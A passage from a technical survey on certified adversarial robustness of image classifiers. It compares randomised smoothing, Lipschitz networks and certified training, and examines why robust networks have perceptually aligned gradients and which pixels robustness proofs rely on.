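The proof uses the base classifier that is easiest to fool among all those with these probabilities. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the image's side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. Moving the image that far towards the boundary leaves half the copies on each side, and the vote is tied. Every other base classifier with the same probabilities tolerates at least as large a change, so the radius holds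 for all of them. No larger radius can be proved from the probabilities alone, because the base classifier could be the one with the flat boundary.

Smoothing also limits sensitivity. For each class, $\Phi^{-1}$ of its probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. Both approaches can also make saliency maps based on input gradients clearer. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) reports unusually clear maps, and averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input also gives clearer ones.

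### Estimating the probabilities

Computing $p_A$ exactly is not feasible for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to count how often that class wins. From the count it computes a lower limit on $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. It then assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up. If the class wins 90,000 times, the radius in the example drops only from 0.641 to 0.632. With 900 wins out of 1,000, it would drop to about 0.55.

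The guarantee is probabilistic because there is a 0.1% chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces too large a radius. Otherwise, the guarantee covers every image in the ball.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the formula gives only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when the noise level σ is 0.5.

Classifying an image takes fewer noisy copies than certifying the result. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds to classify an image from 100 copies and 110 seconds to certify one. With 100 copies, it declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker may also be able to make the program abstain with a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

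Later methods need less computation. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) certify fixed radii in stages, using up to 55 times fewer samples. They also average the scores of 3 to 10 networks, which makes answers under noise more consistent and raises the average certified radius by 5% to 21%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certifies images nearly ten times faster by approximating the network as linear around the input.

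### The noise level as the constraint

In randomised smoothing, the noise is the regulariser. More noise allows larger radii but hides details that the classifier needs. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, natural accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, it typically moves a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by a distance of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius in the example.

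Smoothing does not constrain the network's weights. Cohen and colleagues compared it with a 2018 method that trains on provable bounds, using the same small network design for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attributed this to over-regularisation in the older method, which often left many of a network's weights at exactly zero.

An ordinary classifier does badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) keeps the ordinary classifier and puts a second network in front of it to remove the noise. The theorem still applies, because the two networks together count as one base classifier.

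Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, use a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. At step t, their training images have the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x$ plus noise of variance $1 - \alpha_t$, so the right step for a noise level σ is the one where

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

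For σ = 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, $\alpha_t$ is 0.8. The program multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, uses the model to estimate the clean image, and classifies the result. A single denoising pass gave more accurate classifications than the usual sequence of steps, probably because each extra step adds fresh noise and destroys information. Without training any network, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, which was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result.

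The denoised images still differ somewhat from real ones. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore search for noise that the denoiser handles badly and train the classifier on the resulting images (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*). Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network to recognise noisy images directly (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*). On ImageNet, their network improves certified accuracy over diffusion-based methods by an average of 5.3% and uses 85 times less computing.

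### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table shows some of the strongest results for Lipschitz networks and smoothing, with the 2022 diffusion results for comparison. All radii are ℓ2, and the LipNeXt radii on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| Dataset | Method | Natural (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0 | 73.2 at 0.14; 58.8 at 0.28; 43.3 at 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt with generated images (2026) | 92.7 | 81.7 at 0.14; 68.6 at 0.28; 55.8 at 0.42 |
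| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned (2022) | 91.2 | 79.3 at 0.25; 65.5 at 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion denoising, hard noise (2025) | 75.2 | 69.6 at 0.25; 62.8 at 0.5; 46.6 at 1.0 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for 0.14 (2026) | 57.0 | 41.2 at 0.14 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for 1.0 (2026) | 41.0 | 22.4 at 1.0 |
| ImageNet | Diffusion denoising (2022) | 82.8 | 71.1 at 0.5 |
| ImageNet | Diffusion denoising, hard noise (2025) | 79 | 74 at 0.5; 64 at 1.0 |

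On ImageNet at radius 1.0, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as LipNeXt and has nearly twice the natural accuracy. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the margin of error is about nine points either way, but the gap is much larger. Carlini and colleagues had already certified 54.3% of 1,000 images at this radius.

On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are closer. The 2022 smoothing result is still higher than the 2025 one at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, probably because its classifier is much larger and was pretrained on other images. It is also higher than LipNeXt's result at a radius of 0.42, since its certified accuracy is 65.5% even at the larger radius of 0.5.

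Much of LipNeXt's performance comes from images produced by a diffusion model. Without them, further enlarging the network raised natural accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Comparing the three families

| | Certified training with a verifier | Lipschitz networks | Randomised smoothing |
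|---|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2, or ℓ∞ for distance nets | ℓ2, or ℓ1 with other kinds of noise |
| Guarantee | Deterministic | Deterministic | Probabilistic, usually 99.9% per image |
| Scale | Mostly seven-layer networks and images up to 64 pixels wide | Two billion parameters, full-size ImageNet | Any classifier, full-size ImageNet |
| Computing for an answer | One run | One run | About 100 runs or more |
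| Computing for a certificate | Seconds, or over 1,000 seconds in hard cases | No extra runs | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
| Main source of regularisation | Interval loss | Layer limits and demand for large leads | Noise level |

Smoothing is especially slow when the denoiser needs a lot of computation. Lei and colleagues needed 52 minutes on one graphics processor to certify a single ImageNet image with a method that runs many denoising steps. Of the three methods, only Lipschitz networks are practical for applications that need a certificate with every answer.

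However, their guarantee depends on a correct value for the constant. A common method for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which flawed software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

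Radii in different norms are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values to change by 8/255 at once, which moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of 443/255, well outside an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. But that ℓ2 radius allows a single value to change by 36/255, which the ℓ∞ radius does not, so neither region contains the other.

A guarantee in one norm implies a weaker one in the other. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ box of radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius √3072 ε, or about 55.4ε, so an ℓ2 guarantee at 0.5 covers the whole box at 2/255. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 65.5% at that ℓ∞ radius, with 91.2% natural accuracy. Its certified accuracy is about the same as that of the interval-trained competition network, and its natural accuracy is almost eight points higher. However, smoothing uses larger networks and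 extra training data, and its guarantee is only probabilistic.

This advantage disappears at 8/255, where covering the box requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Carlini and colleagues certified only 35.5% of images at the smaller radius of 1.0, about the same share as the competition network certifies for the whole box. The same radius covers a smaller box in larger images. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers a box of only 0.66/255, less than one brightness level.

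## Why the gradients of robust networks look like the object

The claim that robust networks are easier to understand began with saliency maps, which for many robust networks show the outline of the object instead of the usual noise. Most of this evidence comes from networks made robust by adversarial training or a penalty on the gradient. These networks resist known attacks, but nobody has proved them robust.

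### The first observations

Attack programs follow the input gradient to find the pixels worth changing. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore added a penalty on the size of the gradient to the training loss. They expected smoother gradients to be harder to exploit and easier to read. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), which includes much of the same work, warns against smoothing noisy saliency maps afterwards, the usual remedy. Attackers use the raw gradient, so a smoothed map can hide how sensitive the network is to background pixels.

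The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. Adversarial examples made for the penalised networks fooled the others equally well, but people in an experiment rated the resulting mistakes as more legitimate. An altered digit, for instance, tended to resemble the digit the attacker was aiming for.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, saw a similar effect after adversarial training. They plotted the gradient of the loss for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The only processing they did was to rescale the values and clip the extreme ones. The gradients of the robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object, while those of the ordinary networks had no pattern a person could recognise.

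Tsipras and colleagues also attacked the networks at radii far larger than the ones used in training. They trained one CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.314 and attacked it at 4.7, which is 15 times as large. Attacks on a robust network often produced images that looked like members of another class, whereas attacks on an ordinary network produced noisy versions of the original photographs. They judged these images by eye and called the gradient experiments exploratory.

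Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the layer just before the scores. They call its activity R(x) the representation of image x. Starting from one photograph, they changed the pixels until the representation matched that of an unrelated photograph:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

An ordinary network gave the changed image almost the same representation as $x_2$, although the image still looked like $x_1$. When the network was adversarially trained, the changed image came to resemble $x_2$, even if $x_1$ was pure noise or $x_2$ came from a class absent from the training data.

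In another experiment they picked a single neuron in the same layer and changed an image to raise the neuron's activity. Ordinary networks produce meaningless patterns in this test unless the researcher adds a prior, a rule that favours natural-looking images. The rule makes the pictures clearer but also makes it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network. The robust networks produced recognisable features without any such rule. One neuron added stripes and another added red limbs, whatever the starting image was.

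### An argument from what people ignore

Tsipras and colleagues explain these results with an argument that has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Sufficiently small changes to an image do not affect what people see in it.
2. The answer of a robust network does not depend on such changes either.
3. A robust network therefore relies on the features that people rely on.

If the gradient shows what the network relies on, it should then look like the object.

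People overlook such small changes almost by definition, because researchers choose radii at which this holds. Robust networks are still partly sensitive to them. The CIFAR-10 network that Tsipras and colleagues trained at 8/255 classified 79.57% of unaltered test images correctly and 41.93% under attack, so the attack turned a correct classification into a wrong one on almost 38% of the images. A stable output also does not guarantee stable activity inside the network, since changes in one layer can cancel out in the next.

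More importantly, the conclusion does not follow, because a network that ignores everything people ignore may still not use the features people use. Suppose that photographs of ships have an average blue value of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, because of the sea and sky, and that all other photographs have an average of 0.45. A classifier that labels an image "ship" when its average is above 0.55 has a margin of 0.10 on a typical image. At radius 8/255, an attacker can shift the average by only about 0.03, so the classifier is robust on such images even though it does not detect the ship itself. Its gradient is the same for every pixel's blue value, so the saliency map is uniformly blue.

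The argument therefore needs evidence about which features a network uses once it has given up the patterns that small changes can destroy.

### Patterns that predict but cannot be seen

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether ordinary networks use patterns that are invisible to people. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change δ to each image:

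$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

In one experiment, they attacked each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, it reached 63.3% accuracy when the new labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

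The attack may have added a little visible evidence for the new class, which could explain part of this result. A stricter version of the experiment gives every class a fixed wrong label. If all dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will classify test dogs as cats, and its accuracy will be very low. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so the invisible patterns do predict the class.

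Another experiment removed these patterns. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image and changed it until its representation in an adversarially trained network matched that of the training image. They then gave the changed image the training image's label. Any pattern the robust network does not use should still come from the unrelated image and so contain no information about the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness. When they built the images from an ordinary network's representation instead, the network trained on them had good natural accuracy but almost no robustness.

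These experiments show that ordinary networks rely on invisible patterns and that a classifier can do without them, but not that the remaining patterns are the ones people use. The definition of a robust feature refers only to the changes an attacker may make, and an image's average blue value easily meets it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks that are both robust and interpretable will need human priors built into their training. The choice of perturbation ball is such a prior, but it only specifies which changes the network should ignore.

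The experiments also matter for explanations of ordinary networks. If a network relies partly on patterns that people cannot see, an explanation that shows only visible parts omits some of the reasons for its answer. A better explanation method cannot fix this unless the network also changes.

Other researchers dispute how cleanly the two kinds of feature separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. If they are, it argues, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

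*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which are adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and do not directly use any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. Such examples weaken the argument from what people ignore, because training that only closes a blind spot does not necessarily bring a network's features closer to people's.

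### A data model with one robust feature

Tsipras and colleagues also analysed an artificial classification task in which everything can be calculated. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input equals the label with probability p, which is 0.95 in their example. Each of the other d inputs is noise with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak input alone predicts the label barely better than chance. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training finds a classifier that relies on this average. An attacker who may change every input by 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The attacker cannot change the sign of the first input, so a classifier that uses only that input is right 95% of the time, with or without the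 attack.

No classifier can do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if natural accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then accuracy under this attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

or 19δ when p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy can therefore keep at most 19% under attack.

Adversarial training finds the robust solution here because the worst-case loss of a linear classifier contains the term $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, the same penalty that interval bounds add to a single affine layer. This penalty removes the weight from any input whose correlation with the label is too small compared with ε. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so ordinary training spreads the gradient over 10,000 noisy inputs, while adversarial training concentrates it on one. Linear classifiers that separate handwritten fives from sevens behaved similarly. After ordinary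 training they gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, and after adversarial training only to strongly correlated ones.

The model explains why a robust gradient is less noisy, but not why it should look like the object. The first input is robust only because its values are large compared with ε. It could equally represent a ship's hull or a photographer's watermark.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the assumption that no available feature is both robust and almost always right. Human vision suggests that photographs may contain such features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task that has a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, but only robust training finds it. The theorem therefore shows that robustness can reduce accuracy, but not how much of the loss on real photographs is unavoidable.

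A second artificial task, from Ilyas and colleagues, concerns the direction of the gradient. The two classes are clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, and both have the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary. The gradient of the best ordinary classifier points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. It gives large weights to inputs that vary little, even if the classes hardly differ there. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 radius has the same effect as replacing Σ with

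$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the radius grows.

For two inputs with μ = (1, 0.2) and variances of 1 and 0.01, the ordinary gradient points along (1, 20), at an angle of 76 degrees to μ. With λ = 10, the robust gradient is at 49 degrees, closer to the line between the class averages. For photographs, the difference between an average ship and an average dog might well look meaningful. But the gradient turns this way because the formula adds a multiple of I, which comes from an attacker's limit that treats all inputs equally. This doesn't establish whether human perception also treats them equally.

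### When the gradient resembles the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, give an explanation that does not mention human features at all. Consider a linear classifier that answers according to the sign of w·x. Its gradient is w everywhere, and the ℓ2 distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

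$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\lVert w \rVert_2} = \lVert x \rVert_2 \,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment of the two. For a linear classifier, alignment and robustness are thus the same number. If x = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), both are 3. They reach their maximum of 5 when w points in the same direction as x, so the most robust linear classifier for an image has a gradient that is a copy of that image.

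The equality fails when the score has a constant term. For example, if the score is w·x + 10 with w = (4, −3), the image (3, 4) is at a distance of 2 from the boundary, but its alignment with the gradient is zero.

Around any typical image, a deep ReLU network is also a linear function plus a constant. If none of its layers adds a constant, doubling all the pixel values doubles the scores, and a form of the equality still holds. The distance to the boundary, estimated by treating the network as linear, equals the alignment between the image and the gradient of the lead over the nearest rival class. Real networks do add constants, and Etmann and colleagues prove that the estimated distance is then at most the alignment plus a term that depends on those constants. A network can therefore become more robust without becoming more aligned.

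They tested this on 16 MNIST networks and on a large ImageNet network, which they fine-tuned with gradient penalties of different strengths. They attacked 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST it rose at first and then levelled off, because the constant terms became more important.

The results were reversed for individual images. Within an MNIST network, the images farthest from the boundary had the most aligned gradients, but within an ImageNet network there was no visible correlation. The theory therefore explains why a more robust ImageNet network has more aligned gradients overall, but cannot predict which photographs will have aligned gradients. Etmann and colleagues attribute this to the network's strong non-linearity, and suspect the penalty makes the network more linear.

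Alignment is also an imperfect measure of interpretability. A saliency map that copied the whole photograph would have the highest possible alignment, but would not show which parts mattered. Alignment also depends on how pixel values are coded. On MNIST, black pixels have the value zero, so the gradient there adds nothing to w·x, even if the network responds strongly to the absence of a stroke.

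### Robustness off the data manifold

Realistic photographs are a tiny part of the space of all possible images. Researchers call this part the data manifold and often picture it as a thin curved sheet. Starting from a photograph of a ship, a small move along the sheet leads to another realistic photograph, such as one with the ship turned slightly, while a move off the sheet adds something like static. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that a network's gradients look like objects when the network is less sensitive to moves off the manifold than to moves along it.

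They measure this by adding random noise u to an image and comparing the effect of its off-manifold part with the effect of all of it:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

They prove that, for very small noise, this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If a gradient has length 3 along the manifold and length 1 off it, the ratio and the share are both 1/(9 + 1), or 10%.

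The theorem comes close to restating the definition. It doesn't explain why robustness training should reduce sensitivity off the manifold more than sensitivity along it, when a gradient penalty or an attack treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues point to the training images, which all lie on the manifold. A network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell a ship from a dog, so the classification loss counteracts the penalty there, but nothing counteracts it off the manifold. For linear models with a penalty on squared weights, this is exact, because the trained weights are a combination of the training images. For deep networks, the argument is plausible but unproven.

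They also separate the signal in a realistic photograph, which predicts the class, from distractors such as an irrelevant background. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of each class, contain only signal. In practice, though, the background often predicts the class. If ships usually appear on water, the water is part of the signal, and even an ideal saliency map may highlight it.

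To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, with added noise and with adversarial training, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate which directions run along the manifold. To avoid judging gradients by eye, they compared them with the direction in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more typical. Their similarity measure, LPIPS, usually agrees well with human judgements. All three training methods went through the same regimes as their strength increased:

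| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Natural accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High but falling | Roughly constant | High | Little alignment |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along the manifold | Roughly constant | Still high | Best alignment |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Alignment declines |

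Networks with little or no robustness training were more sensitive off the manifold than along it, which fits their noisy saliency maps. Alignment also rose on ImageNet, but on a version with 64-pixel images it fell again when the training was too strong. Srinivas and colleagues also added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. Even the ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

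The decline in alignment at high strength is evidence against a simple reading of the argument from what people ignore. If more robustness always meant more human features, alignment should keep rising. The equality for linear classifiers also predicts a steady rise, but Etmann and colleagues compare the gradient with the image itself, so the two sets of results do not strictly conflict. The main weakness of the newer test is that no person judged whether the gradients showed the right class. It used a diffusion model in place of an ideal classifier, and LPIPS, which compares the activity of another network, in place of human judgment.

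### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robustness produces aligned gradients, aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks on unaltered images only and added a term for the direction of the gradient:

$$L_{\text{standard}} + \lambda \sum_{t} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_t,\; g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

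Here $f(x)_t$ is the score of class t, and g(x, t) is a target direction that should make the image look more like that class. The crudest target points from the image towards an arbitrary training photograph of class t. The most elaborate is the difference between the changes a diffusion model would make when it is given the class and when it is not.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy under a strong attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The arbitrary-photograph target raised this to 46.63% and the diffusion target to 55.39%, close to the 60.82% from adversarial training. Natural accuracy fell from 93.61% to about 79% with both targets. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion target reached 65.96%, against 46.33% for adversarial training. Raising λ made the gradients look more like the target classes and made the networks more robust.

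The crudest target succeeded even though the direction towards one arbitrary photograph describes a class poorly. This raises the possibility that forcing the gradient into almost any regular pattern makes a network smoother and so harder to attack. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) ran controls that address this. They trained networks to have small gradients that match a given set of saliency maps, which they had smoothed by averaging over noisy copies of each image. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results.

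| Training | Natural (%) | Under attack, ℓ2 80/255 (%) | Under attack, ℓ∞ 4/255 (%) | Under attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00 | 11.84 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Small gradients only | 85.41 | 58.96 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| Matching an ordinary network's maps | 84.39 | 53.84 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
| Matching a robust network's maps, pixels shuffled | 85.70 | 58.20 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
| Matching a robust network's maps | 85.69 | 63.71 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
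| Adversarial | 90.34 | 75.14 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

Matching shuffled maps, which have no visible structure, raised accuracy at 4/255 from 0.74% to 29.19%. Matching the intact maps instead added another 17 points. More than half of the benefit therefore comes from smaller gradients, but the maps' pattern also matters. When Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels on MNIST, robustness fell gradually as the share increased.

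These maps came from an adversarially trained network, so they may transfer some of its robustness for reasons unrelated to how clear they look. Noack and colleagues reply that the smoothed maps worked better than the raw gradients of the same robust network, with 46.64% against 39.93% at 4/255. Ganz and colleagues' results are better evidence, since their targets do not depend on any robust network. Training for aligned gradients therefore appears to bring some robustness, but adversarial training on the same CIFAR-10 images with similar networks usually brings more.

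### How little robustness is enough

A network can have aligned gradients without being very robust. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained the same CIFAR-10 network at four radii and attacked each version at 4/255 and 8/255.

| Training radius | Natural (%) | Under attack at 4/255 (%) | Under attack at 8/255 (%) | Gradient, judged by eye |
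|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 | Noisy |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 | Aligned |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 | Aligned |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 | Aligned |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 | Aligned |

Training at one brightness level was enough to align the gradients, and it did not reduce natural accuracy. Large attacks on these networks also changed images in recognisable ways, such as turning a cat into a dog or a frog into a deer. The evidence for alignment is a small set of pictures. The attack used only ten steps, so a stronger attack would probably lower the accuracies further.

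A less subjective test gave a similar result. Aggarwal and colleagues used heat maps from networks trained on bird photographs to draw a box around each bird. The box was accurate on 60.37% of images for an ordinary network and on 77.93% after adversarial training at the smallest of three radii. At the largest radius, the box was accurate on 69.93% of images, and classification accuracy was 70.02%, compared with 81.12% for the ordinary network. These results and the regimes that Srinivas and colleagues found both suggest that moderate robustness training is better for gradients than strong training.

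Aligned gradients therefore do not require a heavy constraint on the network, at least with adversarial training. They are also poor evidence of robustness, since the network trained at 1/255 has clear saliency maps but fails on more than 95% of images when attacked at 8/255.

### Work from 2026

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) extends the geometric explanation by studying the set of all images that a network accepts as examples of a concept. It proposes that attacks succeed because this set has far more dimensions than the corresponding set for people. In CLIP, a network that matches images with text, samples from the set for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise. As the hypothesis predicts, more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images were farther from those sets. This is a correlation across networks, and a set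 with fewer dimensions could still differ from the human one.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier to steer an image generator, because following its gradient should add features that people associate with the class. The paper cites a 2021 finding that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same, and argues that adversarial training prevents this because the attack depends on the gradient. The protection is only partial, because adding the same function of the image to every class's score changes each score's gradient but none of the leads, so the loss and the attack stay the same. A saliency map avoids this problem if it is based on the loss or on a lead rather than on a single score.

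*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) applies aligned gradients to counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. It accepts the off-manifold account and uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to decide which changes count as small, so that the altered image stays realistic. These networks are always separate from the classifier being explained. The altered images are realistic partly because of the robust networks, so a convincing image does not show that the classifier itself relies on features people would recognise.

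## What provably robust networks rely on

Most of the saliency maps in the previous section came from networks that resist known attacks but have no proof of robustness. Far fewer researchers have looked at what provably robust networks respond to. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, made the most direct comparison by running a verifier on networks from ordinary, adversarial and certified training and examining which pixels the successful proofs depended on.

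### Taking a proof apart

A verifier's proof is a set of limits on thousands of neurons, so it is hard to learn much by reading it directly. Banerjee and colleagues therefore look only at the layer just before the scores. For each neuron in this layer, the verifier computes a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ that hold throughout the perturbation ball. Banerjee and colleagues call this interval a proof feature. The scores are weighted sums of these neurons, so each feature's contribution to the proof is easy to calculate.

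Pruning a feature means setting all of its neuron's outgoing weights to zero. A set of features is sufficient if the verifier can still prove robustness with every other feature pruned. There are far too many sets to test them all, so Banerjee and colleagues rank the features by a priority score:

$$P_i = |c_i| \, \max(|l_i|, |u_i|)$$

Here $c_i$ is the weight of neuron $i$ in the correct class's lead over a rival class. Pruning the feature can change the lower bound on that lead by at most this score.

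Their algorithm, ProFIt, then checks whether the top half of the features by priority is sufficient. If it is, ProFIt discards the bottom half and searches the top half the same way. If not, it keeps the top half permanently and searches the bottom half for the missing features. With 1,000 neurons this takes at most 11 checks, and each is quick because only the last layer changes. The final set is always sufficient, but it may not be the smallest possible.

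Suppose that four neurons give the lead $2h_1 + h_2 - h_3 + 0.5h_4$, and that their intervals are [2, 3], [1, 2], [0, 1] and [0, 1]. The lower limit on the lead is 4 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 4, so the network is robust. The priorities are 6, 2, 1 and 0.5. The top two neurons alone give a lower limit of 5, so ProFIt discards the others. The top neuron alone gives 4, which is also enough, so the proof needs only that neuron. The discarded neurons include $h_3$, which counted against the correct class, so a small sufficient set can leave out evidence against the answer.

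To find the pixels behind a feature, Banerjee and colleagues give each pixel j its own radius $\varepsilon_j$ and measure how the middle of the feature's interval moves as that radius grows:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial l}{\partial \varepsilon_j} + \frac{\partial u}{\partial \varepsilon_j}\right)$$

These values form a gradient map when drawn as an image. This map resembles a saliency map but describes the whole ball instead of a single image.

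### Which pixels the proofs use

Banerjee and colleagues used the first 500 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. They tested ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and networks trained with CROWN-IBP or COLT. CROWN-IBP relies on interval bounds, while COLT attacks the network's hidden layers during training and has no interval loss. The main comparison used small radii, 0.02 on MNIST and 0.2/255 on CIFAR-10, because the ordinary networks are not provably robust at larger ones.

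In the ordinary networks, the highest-priority feature depended on parts of the object and many background pixels. With adversarial training, it depended on less of the background. With CROWN-IBP, it depended on almost none of the background, but also on less of the object. COLT fell in between, with little background and more of the object than CROWN-IBP. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that proofs rely on fewer pixels as training regularises the network more strongly.

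The choice of verifier made little difference, since different verifiers gave the same top feature in more than 95% of cases. But raising the training radius from 0.1 to 0.3 on MNIST removed further pixels from the maps of both the adversarially trained and the COLT networks.

A penalty on the weights could explain this pattern. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that adversarial training of two-layer ReLU networks acts like an ℓ1 penalty, which leaves only a few pixels with any influence. Interval bounds contain a stronger version of this penalty, which would remove more of the weakly predictive pixels from both the background and the object. This would explain why CROWN-IBP loses both, but nobody has tested this on these networks.

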